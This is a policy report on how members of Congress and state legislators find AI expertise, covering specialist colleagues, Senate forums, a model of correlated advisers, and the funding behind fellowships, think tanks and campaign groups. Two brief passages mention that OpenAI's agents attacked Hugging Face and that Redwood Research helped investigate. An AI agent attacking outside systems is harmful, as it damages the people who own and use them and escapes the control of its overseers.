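Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, is the best-documented example of a legislator whom colleagues turn to on AI. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company. Beyer said in 2023 that Obernolte would have to be one of the first people he talked to about any draft AI bill, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald. The AP story behind TRT World's *US Congressman goes to school to study AI, returns worried and anxious* calls Obernolte one of the people lawmakers seek out with questions about AI. More recently, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, talked of the need to "get Jay's legislation done".

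In 2023 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared Obernolte to Bill Nelson, a former astronaut whose Senate colleagues asked him about space. Allen said Obernolte was trying to play the same role on AI in the House, but declined to say whether he had succeeded.

Rep. Jay Obernolte designed the House AI task force, which he chaired in 2024, so that other members could take cues from it. It had 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats and held 25 hearings and roundtables in ten months, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). In Orange County Coast's profile, *Rep. Jay Obernolte is driving the AI conversation in Congress*, he said members would settle their disagreements within the group and then promote the agreed proposals across the House. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the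 task force, said Obernolte didn't push his own conclusions and encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves. If so, the House gained two dozen members with some training in AI, which is better than having one expert whom the other 23 follow.

Legislators who follow a specialist colleague also follow his changes of mind. In 2023 Obernolte often said that the biggest risk from AI was not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes. He compared chatbots to parrots and worried more about data privacy than about human extinction. Beyer later told the AP that no robots with red eyes would be coming after us any time soon, though the image is common and he may not have taken it from Obernolte. By July 2026 Obernolte was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would make frontier developers plan for severe risks. A Republican who copied him would have dismissed catastrophic risk in 2023 and backed a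 bill on it in 2026, perhaps without looking at the evidence either time.

Beyer has put in the most work. He enrolled in a master's course in machine learning in his seventies, and in September 2026 he organised a letter from ten representatives, three of them Republicans, asking House leaders to take up AI safety legislation at once. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* counts several "AI policy heavy-hitters" among the signatories, who included Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives her equal credit for the letter. Specialists can advise colleagues on how to vote on a bill, but the Speaker decides whether it gets a vote. Johnson cancelled the last day of votes that week, and the House left for its election recess.

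Trahan's standing seems to come mostly from being Obernolte's partner. In June 2026 the two published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes as the product of bipartisan negotiation. They later split it into 11 bills so it wouldn't have to go through as many as eight committees at once. Lieu co-chaired the task force and sponsors the kill switch bill, but holding important positions doesn't show that colleagues defer to him. In 2023 he himself praised Obernolte as an expert.

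The evidence of Nathaniel Moran's influence comes from lobbyists, who told Irwin he was subtly nudging Republicans towards a stronger position on AI safety. Moran rejected this and said lawmakers decide their policies for themselves. Neither account is very reliable, because lobbyists for AI safety have a reason to overstate a Republican ally's influence, and a congressman has a reason not to look like the leader of a faction that disagrees with the president.

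This evidence is all weaker than Fong's, which relies on floor votes. By mid-September 2026 none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor, so there was no voting record to show which members would follow which others.

### Schumer's Insight Forums

The Senate tried to teach its members about AI as a group. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, his main partners on AI legislation. These four senators chose which experts the other 96 would hear at the forums. The first session, in September, brought in the heads of the biggest technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, alongside AI researchers and a few union and civil rights leaders.

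Schumer kept journalists and the public out of that session. Privacy makes it easier to ask basic questions, as García Martínez found with British parliamentarians. But experts outside the room couldn't correct a chief executive's claims, because they didn't know what the claims were.

Critics at the time worried about a different group in the room, fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays specialists to work in government. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico report from October 2023, identified at least two of them in photographs of the session. They worked for Rounds and Heinrich, and Young's office had a Horizon fellow working on biosecurity. Horizon's first money came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who attended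 the forum, said the wider network's focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature" of reality. She feared it would draw senators away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and towards a licensing system that would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

Her fear was reasonable, but it doesn't seem to have come true. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that asked for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left the committees to write the laws. Green-Lowe says two reports mentioned existential risk only in dismissive footnotes. The roadmap appears to be one of them, and the House task force's report is probably the other. Congress didn't pass a licensing system either. Having people near the organisers clearly wasn't enough to determine the outcome, and a call for more research money would have suited the companies and universities in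 the room at least as well as it suited safety advocates.

### What concentration costs

Suppose a senator asks ten advisers what a mandatory audit would cost an AI developer, and each is typically wrong by about $10 million. If their mistakes are unrelated, many cancel out, and the average of the ten answers is typically wrong by only about $3 million. But if all ten took their starting figure from the same think tank report, any error in that figure affects every answer, and averaging won't remove it.

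Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the advisers' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The usual measure of error is the variance, the average squared error. When advisers are equally good and each pair has the same correlation, a share *r* of each one's variance is common to all of them and the remaining 1 − *r* is their own. Averaging *n* advisers divides their own part by *n* and leaves the common part alone. The average therefore has a variance of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single adviser. With *m* fully independent advisers it would be 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

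*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent advisers (10 divided by 5.5). The senator's typical error falls from $10 million with one adviser to about $7.4 million with ten, so meeting all ten reduces it by only about a quarter.

| Advisers consulted | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
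| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between advisers' judgments is *r*, a group of them can't be worth more than 1/*r* independent advisers, however many a senator adds. At a correlation of 0.5 that limit is two, so two independent advisers are better than any number of advisers with that correlation.

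Nobody seems to have measured *r* for people who advise Congress on AI, and it surely differs from one question to the next. But there are good reasons to think it is well above zero. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND, a large research institute, testified on the long-term risks of AI to a Senate subcommittee alongside Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring and funded almost all of the Georgetown centre, and that RAND's chief executive had been the centre's founding director. A senator who heard the two men agree therefore had some reason to treat this as weaker evidence than agreement between two independent advisers.

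Both institutions said that their funder doesn't influence their findings. That may well be true, but *r* could still be high, because a funder tends to choose people whose reasoning it already finds convincing, and they tend to read the same papers and go to the same conferences. Whether the money changed anyone's mind matters for judging their integrity but doesn't affect the calculation. Similar employers can have the same effect. Although staff at rival AI companies disagree about plenty, their estimates of what regulation would cost probably err in the same direction. Academics who study bias in existing systems may share blind spots about future ones.

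Aides can also mistake one source for many. In April 2023 Alstott said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. An aide who then asked colleagues in other offices about the idea might have heard it from several of them and thought it had broad support, even though they had all heard it from the same researcher.

The calculation is about shared errors, though, and advisers can also agree because they are all right. Climate scientists agree about a great deal, and that is no reason to look for a less correlated group of them. A legislator can't tell whether advisers are right or share an error by counting how many agree. It helps more to ask where each adviser got the figure and to look for someone who would have reached it in a different way.

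### The case for relying on a few people

The formula assumes that all the advisers are equally good. An adviser whose typical error is half as large as everyone else's has a quarter of the variance, and so is worth four independent average advisers, more than twice as much as the ten correlated advisers in the example. If Obernolte understands AI much better than the people who email a member's office, a colleague who listens only to him may be better informed than one who listens to all of them.

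In *When policymakers follow informed expertise*, Grossmann introduces interviews with Fong and Adam Zelizer, another political scientist, by suggesting that lawmakers who follow their best-informed colleagues may be doing the best they can. Fong goes further, claiming that this is how Congress reaches informed decisions when most members know little about most bills. Members have no time to assess each argument themselves, so someone else has to weed out the bad ones. Without a specialist, many would follow the party line or the last lobbyist who visited.

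Colleagues can also hold a specialist to account in a way they can't with a think tank. Fong points out that a sponsor who misleads a regular co-sponsor risks losing a useful ally. Members see each other every week that Congress is in session, and can ask Obernolte in the corridor why his bill turned out different from what he told them.

Deferring to a specialist colleague works best where mistakes come to light. A member who follows bad advice on a farm bill will hear from farmers within the year, but one who follows bad advice on loss of control may hear nothing for years, and those years would look the same whether the specialist was right about the danger or merely lucky. The summer of 2026 was a partial exception. Obernolte and Trahan had put safety rules for the largest models into their June draft, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is some evidence that their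 colleagues were right to trust them.

Legislators share cues mostly with people they already tend to agree with, according to LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer's summary of his own research. His *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* reports two experiments in a state legislature designed to separate the effect of a cue from this similarity. A conservative who asks only conservative specialists probably gets advice that shares some of his errors and so corrects fewer of them. Fong's larger effect across party lines suggests that a trusted colleague in the other party can be more useful. While Obernolte and Trahan worked on one text, members of both parties could take cues from a specialist on each side. Now that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement, members who trust both may have to read the bill themselves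 to judge it.

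## Who pays the fellows and think tanks that advise lawmakers?

A member of Congress who can't follow a trusted colleague on an AI bill will usually ask someone in the office. The best-informed person may be a fellow, a specialist who works in Congress for a year or two while an outside organisation pays the salary. The experts the office calls next often work at think tanks funded by grants. A few donors fund both the fellowships and the think tanks, and some of them have money in companies that the bill would regulate.

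### How an outsider can pay someone in a congressional office

Fellows do much the same work as aides. TechCongress (2026), a non-profit that has placed technologists in Congress for more than ten years, says its fellows help write letters and memos, do research, and staff hearings and meetings. The office pays nothing for this work, and the fellow gets a job that is hard to find without political experience.

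According to Politico's October 2023 report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover the salaries of people working on Capitol Hill or in federal agencies. Each chamber adds its own ethics rules. Under House guidance, offices should not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsoring organisation, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge. In the Senate, anyone on an outside salary who works there for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the chamber's code of conduct.

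The House rule is easier to apply to a company, whose employee obviously shouldn't draft a bill about the company's product, than to a charity, which earns nothing from any bill but may have wanted a particular law for years. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should stay off any issue where their funder has specific policy interests. Applied strictly, his test would keep most AI fellows from working on AI, since an organisation with no opinions on AI policy has little reason to pay for them. It would also restrict older programmes. Travis Moore, a former House aide, modelled TechCongress on a health foundation's fellowships for medical professionals, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), and a health foundation presumably has views on health policy.

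The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the programme that has drawn the most criticism. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policy gets made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts until they find a mutual match. Horizon pays for the placement, which lasts a year or two, and a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress.

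In 2023 most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates got $70,000. In 2024 the median legislative assistant in a House office earned less than $79,000, so a Horizon fellow could easily be one of the better-paid people in the office. Zwetsloot said the pay was still far below what industry offers. He didn't want it too high, because he was looking for people who would later accept a government salary.

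### What Politico found in 2023

Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of its money. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows, before Horizon existed as a separate body. Six congressional offices or committees had taken a fellow.

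| Host | Fellow's background or field | What the host told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (D) | AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides always supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | AI | No reply to several requests |
| Sen. Todd Young (R) | Biosecurity | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | AI, directly from a job at OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on the senator's AI licensing plan |
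| House science committee | AI | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI, since hired full-time | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act |

The headline exaggerated in describing a takeover of Washington by six people among more than 15,000 congressional staff, but the six were well placed. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were Schumer's partners on AI legislation, Blumenthal had just published a licensing framework with Josh Hawley, and both committees handle technology bills. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that its fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues", which is close to what Stretton thinks fellows should never do when their backers have a stake.

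The funder, Open Philanthropy, did have ties to two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The year before, Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, and in 2023 Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is a former roommate of her brother Dario, who runs the company.

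Stretton charged that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write the rules for its own field. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided". He said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. That leaves Moskovitz's own stake in Anthropic as the clearest financial interest. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from it back into his philanthropy, so he won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but he still has some interest in its success because his causes would have more money to spend.

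Deborah Raji and other critics expected licensing, the policy at issue, to shut out small competitors. Levine replied that rules on frontier models fall hardest on companies with vast resources and spare the start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Which of them is right depends on the bill. A licence that only the largest models need costs the leaders money, but it also makes catching up with them more expensive. The two companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This makes it hard to believe that the fellows were there to carry out a plan for both companies.

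Critics also suspected Horizon of choosing fellows who already shared the funder's fears. Zwetsloot said Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, steer fellows to particular congressional offices or pursue policy goals. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy offered to consider candidates who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

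The first 15 fellows don't look like a group selected for one opinion, judging by the short biographies Open Philanthropy published. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. Three had worked at research centres concerned with existential or very long-term risks. Three others had worked on algorithmic bias or AI ethics, and one of them had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which helped to host a Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023 on the harms AI already does to civil rights. Of the two who went to Congress, one had been a supercomputing specialist at Nvidia and the other a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission. Short biographies are weak evidence of what people believe, though, and later groups may have been different.

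David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, objected more narrowly that paying fellows through Horizon looked like a way to mask their connection to Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. He wanted full disclosure. Horizon did list its fellows and their earlier employers on its website, where Politico got some of its information, but a senator who reads a memo on licensing doesn't normally look up who pays its author.

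### Horizon since then

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, counted more than 50 fellows, all of whom had found placements, and reported that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. By July 2026 Horizon had grown to more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors and based its judgement partly on interviews with fellows, who have reason to speak well of it. The retention figure also matters to the critics' case, because a funder who pays for one year of a fellowship may gain an ally who stays in government for a decade.

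The notice Rutgers University carried for the 2027 group offers one or two years of funding and a salary between $78,000 and more than $190,000, depending on experience. The top of this range is above the $174,000 a member of Congress earns. The range also covers fellows at agencies and think tanks, so it doesn't show what a fellow in a House office would get.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in November 2025, counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is evidence against the idea that Horizon serves one party. The article's main concern was chip exports. A Horizon fellow had worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, who in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act to give American customers priority over foreign ones in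 buying the most advanced AI chips. Another had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Banks's office didn't answer when asked whether its fellow had helped with the bill. The timing proves little by itself, because Banks, a Republican senator who worries about China, has his own reasons to restrict chip sales, and his office and Elizabeth Warren's had already written letters together about Nvidia's business there. The bill would have hurt Nvidia but could have helped AI developers in the United States by letting them buy chips first, although Altman had argued that American firms weren't short of advanced chips.

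Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and its many donors span the ideological spectrum and that the host organisation alone decides what a fellow works on. A person close to the institute said that some fellows doubt effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

It is difficult to check who the donors are. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which is based on tax filings, lists the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program ($3.4 million) as the largest funders in 2024. The recorded purpose of the larger grant is "health". Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, which let a donor pay money into an account, take the tax deduction at once, and later recommend where the money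 should go. The filings name the fund but not the original donor, so the source of nearly $11 million of Horizon's 2024 income is not publicly known.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon turns down money from anyone who seems to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. That rule would stop a crude attempt to buy influence, but a sophisticated donor doesn't need to ask for anything, because paying for more experts on biosecurity and advanced AI is already a way of getting Congress to think more about those subjects.

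### Fellows on AI company money, and fellows on nobody's in particular

When Politico asked about Horizon, Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also pay for congressional tech fellows.

The comparison with AAAS didn't help as much as those who made it may have hoped. In December 2023 Politico reported that AAAS had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, including those of Heinrich and Rounds, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The companies' stake was clear without tracing personal ties, because any AI bill would affect them and they were helping to pay for people who advised senators on such bills. AAAS, which has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, stood between the companies and the fellows, and five rivals paying into one programme have less influence over it than a single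 sponsor would. But rivals can share interests, such as keeping liability for accidents low.

If the House's test were applied to both programmes, the AAAS fellows would seem to have the clearer conflict of interest, because their sponsors' profits depend on the law. Yet they have attracted much less attention than Horizon's fellows. A likely reason is that people in Washington already know what Microsoft wants, while a movement that expects AI to threaten humanity makes a more interesting news story.

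TechCongress is the oldest specialised tech programme. Roll Call counted 140 placements by February 2026. Sixteen fellows started in January and interviewed with offices over the next two months, and in April TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) announced placements for 15. Their subjects include AI, cybersecurity, data privacy, export controls and energy, so AI safety is a small part of the work. TechCongress sends equal numbers to Democratic and Republican offices, which guards against partisan bias in placements but doesn't show which experts the programme admits.

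Fellows also don't always end up where they planned. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the Speaker's office, where in 2020 she helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She told Roll Call that the loudest people on social media usually weren't the ones with power in Congress, and that a person's committee and seniority mattered more than good ideas.

By the end of 2025, 35 former TechCongress fellows had become congressional staff, about a quarter of everyone the programme had placed. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, on AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Once fellows join the staff, taxpayers pay their salaries instead of a sponsor. These hires are probably the programme's most useful result for offices where aides rarely stay long enough to master a subject.

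These programmes are more connected than they look from a Senate office. TechCongress and Horizon fellows attended the same launch event in January 2026. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry in a database of grants, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. These sums are modest and don't suggest control. But an office that took one fellow from each programme to get independent views would have three fellows whose programmes were all funded at least partly by Horizon.

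Another kind of fellowship trains people who already work in Congress. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, runs one for mid-career conservatives and helps run a network for more senior people, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's director of AI policy, says aides come to him because a boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. Industry-funded trips are one way AI companies reach congressional offices directly.

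Zwetsloot told Politico that congressional offices ought to have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowship programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst now at the American Enterprise Institute, broadly supports the fellowships but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire.

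### The think tanks

Open Philanthropy gave much more to think tanks than it spent on fellows. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both sums as he saw fit. It gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center opened in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. It also made several grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

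Many of these people and institutions were linked. Horizon's co-founder had worked at CSET, Matheny had founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and both RAND and CSET hosted Horizon fellows. In September 2023 Matheny also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that Anthropic had set up. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Around this time, Matheny was recommending licensing to the House science committee and in the Washington Post.

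RAND and CSET each denied that its funder influences its findings. CSET added that some of its staff emphasise the harms of existing systems, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions. RAND's denial is more convincing than CSET's, because RAND does most of its work for the government and would survive the loss of one donor. CSET's director depended on a single funder, and even a scrupulous director in that position would hesitate over a report arguing that the funder's main worry was a mistake.

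A more generous reading is that Open Philanthropy paid for serious work on advanced AI and national security in 2019, when hardly anyone else would. Without its money, Congress would probably have had to rely on company briefings, not a more balanced set of think tanks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics, compared its methods to those of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had also placed and funded people across Washington. The comparison suggests that think tanks are ordinarily funded by wealthy donors with strong views on technology, which is a reason for disclosure more than for alarm about one donor.

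Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has become more closely connected to Anthropic because Karnofsky now works there. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation, this would be about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its history. Much of it will probably go to causes that effective altruists favour, including AI safety. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, according to the article.

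Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the next wave of this money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings, and estimates it at $40 billion a year. That looks very high beside the co-founders' total, unless share prices rise a lot, but the direction is clear enough. Redwood Research, which took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. In a few years, groups like it could be funded largely by the proceeds of Anthropic shares, and the amount available to give will rise with the value of those shares.

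This would change which conflicts of interest lawmakers should look for. In 2023 the safety groups' main backer was a man who had made his fortune in social media and also owned part of Anthropic. A think tank funded by Anthropic's founders and staff has a more direct financial reason to avoid recommending anything that would put the company out of business. It might still recommend strict rules, which many of these donors say they want.

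### The "doomer industrial complex"

Opponents now use the funding to attack these groups. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion network of effective altruist billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a few donors. In September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the administration's renewed attacks, which its critics called a distraction from growing public concern. The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge about Anthropic's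 allies.

Good evidence shows that a small circle of donors pays for much of the AI safety field, but that doesn't mean those donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI. In a Pew survey, 58 per cent of American adults were concerned that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and most of them have probably never heard of Open Philanthropy. People worry about their jobs, their children's schools and their electricity bills, and the safety groups don't spend much time on any of these.

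The concentration of funding matters to a lawmaker trying to judge how wide support for a bill is. Humans First, a campaign that speaks to Trump's supporters about Big Tech, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. A Republican aide who was visited by Humans First and briefed by RAND could reasonably take this as a sign that populists and defence experts had reached the same view separately. They might have, but the aide would want to know that Open Philanthropy had helped fund both.

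### The industry's side

AI companies and their investors have their own organisations, and they are open about wanting lighter rules. The largest is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were among the donors who gave it $50 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates of either party who want a single national approach to AI. Its advertisements are mostly about the economy or immigration, not AI. Meta put $65 million into two committees for state contests.

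Public First set out to raise $50 million for candidates who want stricter oversight. In February 2026 Anthropic promised $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action. Many newspapers took this as election money, but two months later Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred the group from using the donation to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* notes that the misunderstanding was useful to the group, since candidates are bolder about regulation when they think a wealthy backer will support them. In July Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

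OpenAI's co-founder and Anthropic's chief executive have now paid for opposing campaigns, so a member can't identify the industry's position by asking who pays. Members also have reason to ask whether a dispute over safety rules is partly a dispute between two competitors.

### What they have to disclose

How much a lawmaker can find out depends mostly on the legal form of the organisation.

| Type of body | What the public can see | What usually stays hidden |
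|---|---|---|
| Charity, including most think tanks | Income, spending and top salaries | Who the donors are |
| Private foundation, such as Good Ventures | Every grant it makes | Very little |
| Donor-advised fund | Which organisations got money | Which donor recommended each grant |
| Social welfare group, such as Public First Action | Income and spending | Who the donors are |
| Super PAC | Donors and amounts | Who paid a donor that is itself a non-profit |

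To find out who funds a think tank, one has to search foundations' filings for its name. This works well for Open Philanthropy, which published most of its grants, and that helps explain why journalists have mapped its network in such detail. It doesn't work for companies, which have no duty to publish what they give to think tanks. Critics of the industry have therefore had much less information to work with, and the imbalance in press coverage doesn't necessarily reflect an imbalance in money.

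The rules are loosest for social welfare groups, which US tax law allows to campaign in elections as long as this isn't their main activity. People usually take that to mean less than half of their spending. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, said in early 2026 that his group had raised nearly $50 million. A spokesman didn't answer when Transformer asked whether Carson meant the non-profit or its super PACs. The three super PACs had spent $3.48 million by April, but their filings then showed only one contribution from Public First Action, of $50,000.

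House rules require private witnesses to declare federal grants and foreign government payments related to the subject of a hearing, but a think tank witness doesn't have to disclose a grant from Google or Coefficient. The rules for travel are stricter. The House Committee on Ethics (2026) keeps a public file on trips that private sponsors pay for, which includes MIT's letter inviting a policy assistant on the House science committee to a 2026 seminar on AI. The public record is therefore clearer about who pays for an aide's trip than about who funds aides' briefings.

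Some members want to go further, at least on foreign money. Rep. Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department in a letter published in July to act on undisclosed financial ties between participants in AI policy debates and American adversaries (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). The letter drew on a think tank's report about Chinese and Russian state media campaigning against American AI infrastructure. Evidence of those campaigns doesn't establish that advisers receive hidden payments. But the principle Gooden states, that people in policy debates shouldn't have undisclosed financial relationships, would apply equally to domestic donors.

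### The group that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory audits, closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money to continue. In his last months there, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that donors were funding too much research and too little advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and said the ratio should be reversed.

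He argued that the head of an AI company gets much of the profit and glory from releasing a model early, while the public bears most of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. Car makers had similar reasons to leave out seat belts. He said researchers already understand this incentive well enough that another paper on it adds little, and the remaining work is to change the law. He also addressed reasons for waiting, such as uncertainty about which policies help and a shortage of experienced advocates. He replied that some measures, such as making a company get a second opinion before it deploys a billion-dollar model, are very likely to do good under almost any assumptions. He thought money and willpower would produce advocates, but another few years of papers wouldn't.

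Open Philanthropy had been more cautious. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, but by 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. In 2025, Green-Lowe thought tentative support was no longer enough.

The law gives donors another reason to prefer research. Private foundations face a heavy tax if they pay for lobbying, and charities may do only a limited amount of it, whereas a study of model audits is safe to fund. So a shortage of advocates doesn't necessarily mean that donors misjudged the value of advocacy. Advocacy can also go wrong in ways research seldom does. Green-Lowe himself criticised safety advocates for bypassing legislators to get an executive order on AI from the Biden administration, which he thought had made it harder to pass stronger policies afterwards. A donor could conclude from that episode that more advocates would have done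 more damage, although Green-Lowe's own answer was to insist on sponsors from both parties.

He was also asking for money for his own group, and donors may have thought that others would use it better. The group could point to edits in three offices' bills but no law. Still, his general point looks stronger now than in 2025. When Coxon's resignation put AI safety at the top of the agenda in September 2026, Congress already had draft bills because advocates and a few members had been working on them for years. When large sums for advocacy arrived, $20 million came from Anthropic, a frontier developer. Charitable donors who thought lobbying too risky had left room for a funder with commercial interests that the Center for AI Policy didn't have.

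### State legislators and the Future of Privacy Forum

State legislators depend on outside help even more than members of Congress, since many work part-time and have few or no aides. Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in the first half of 2026. Small legislatures can rarely write such bills from scratch, so the people who bring legislators together to compare drafts have a lot of influence.

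One such body was the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group of lawmakers from most states that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, helped lead. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington non-profit, organised its meetings and brought in speakers. The forum's funders include large technology companies and foundations. The organiser of a meeting has some say over which experts come and which problems seem urgent, though the companies' funding gave them no vote in the group.

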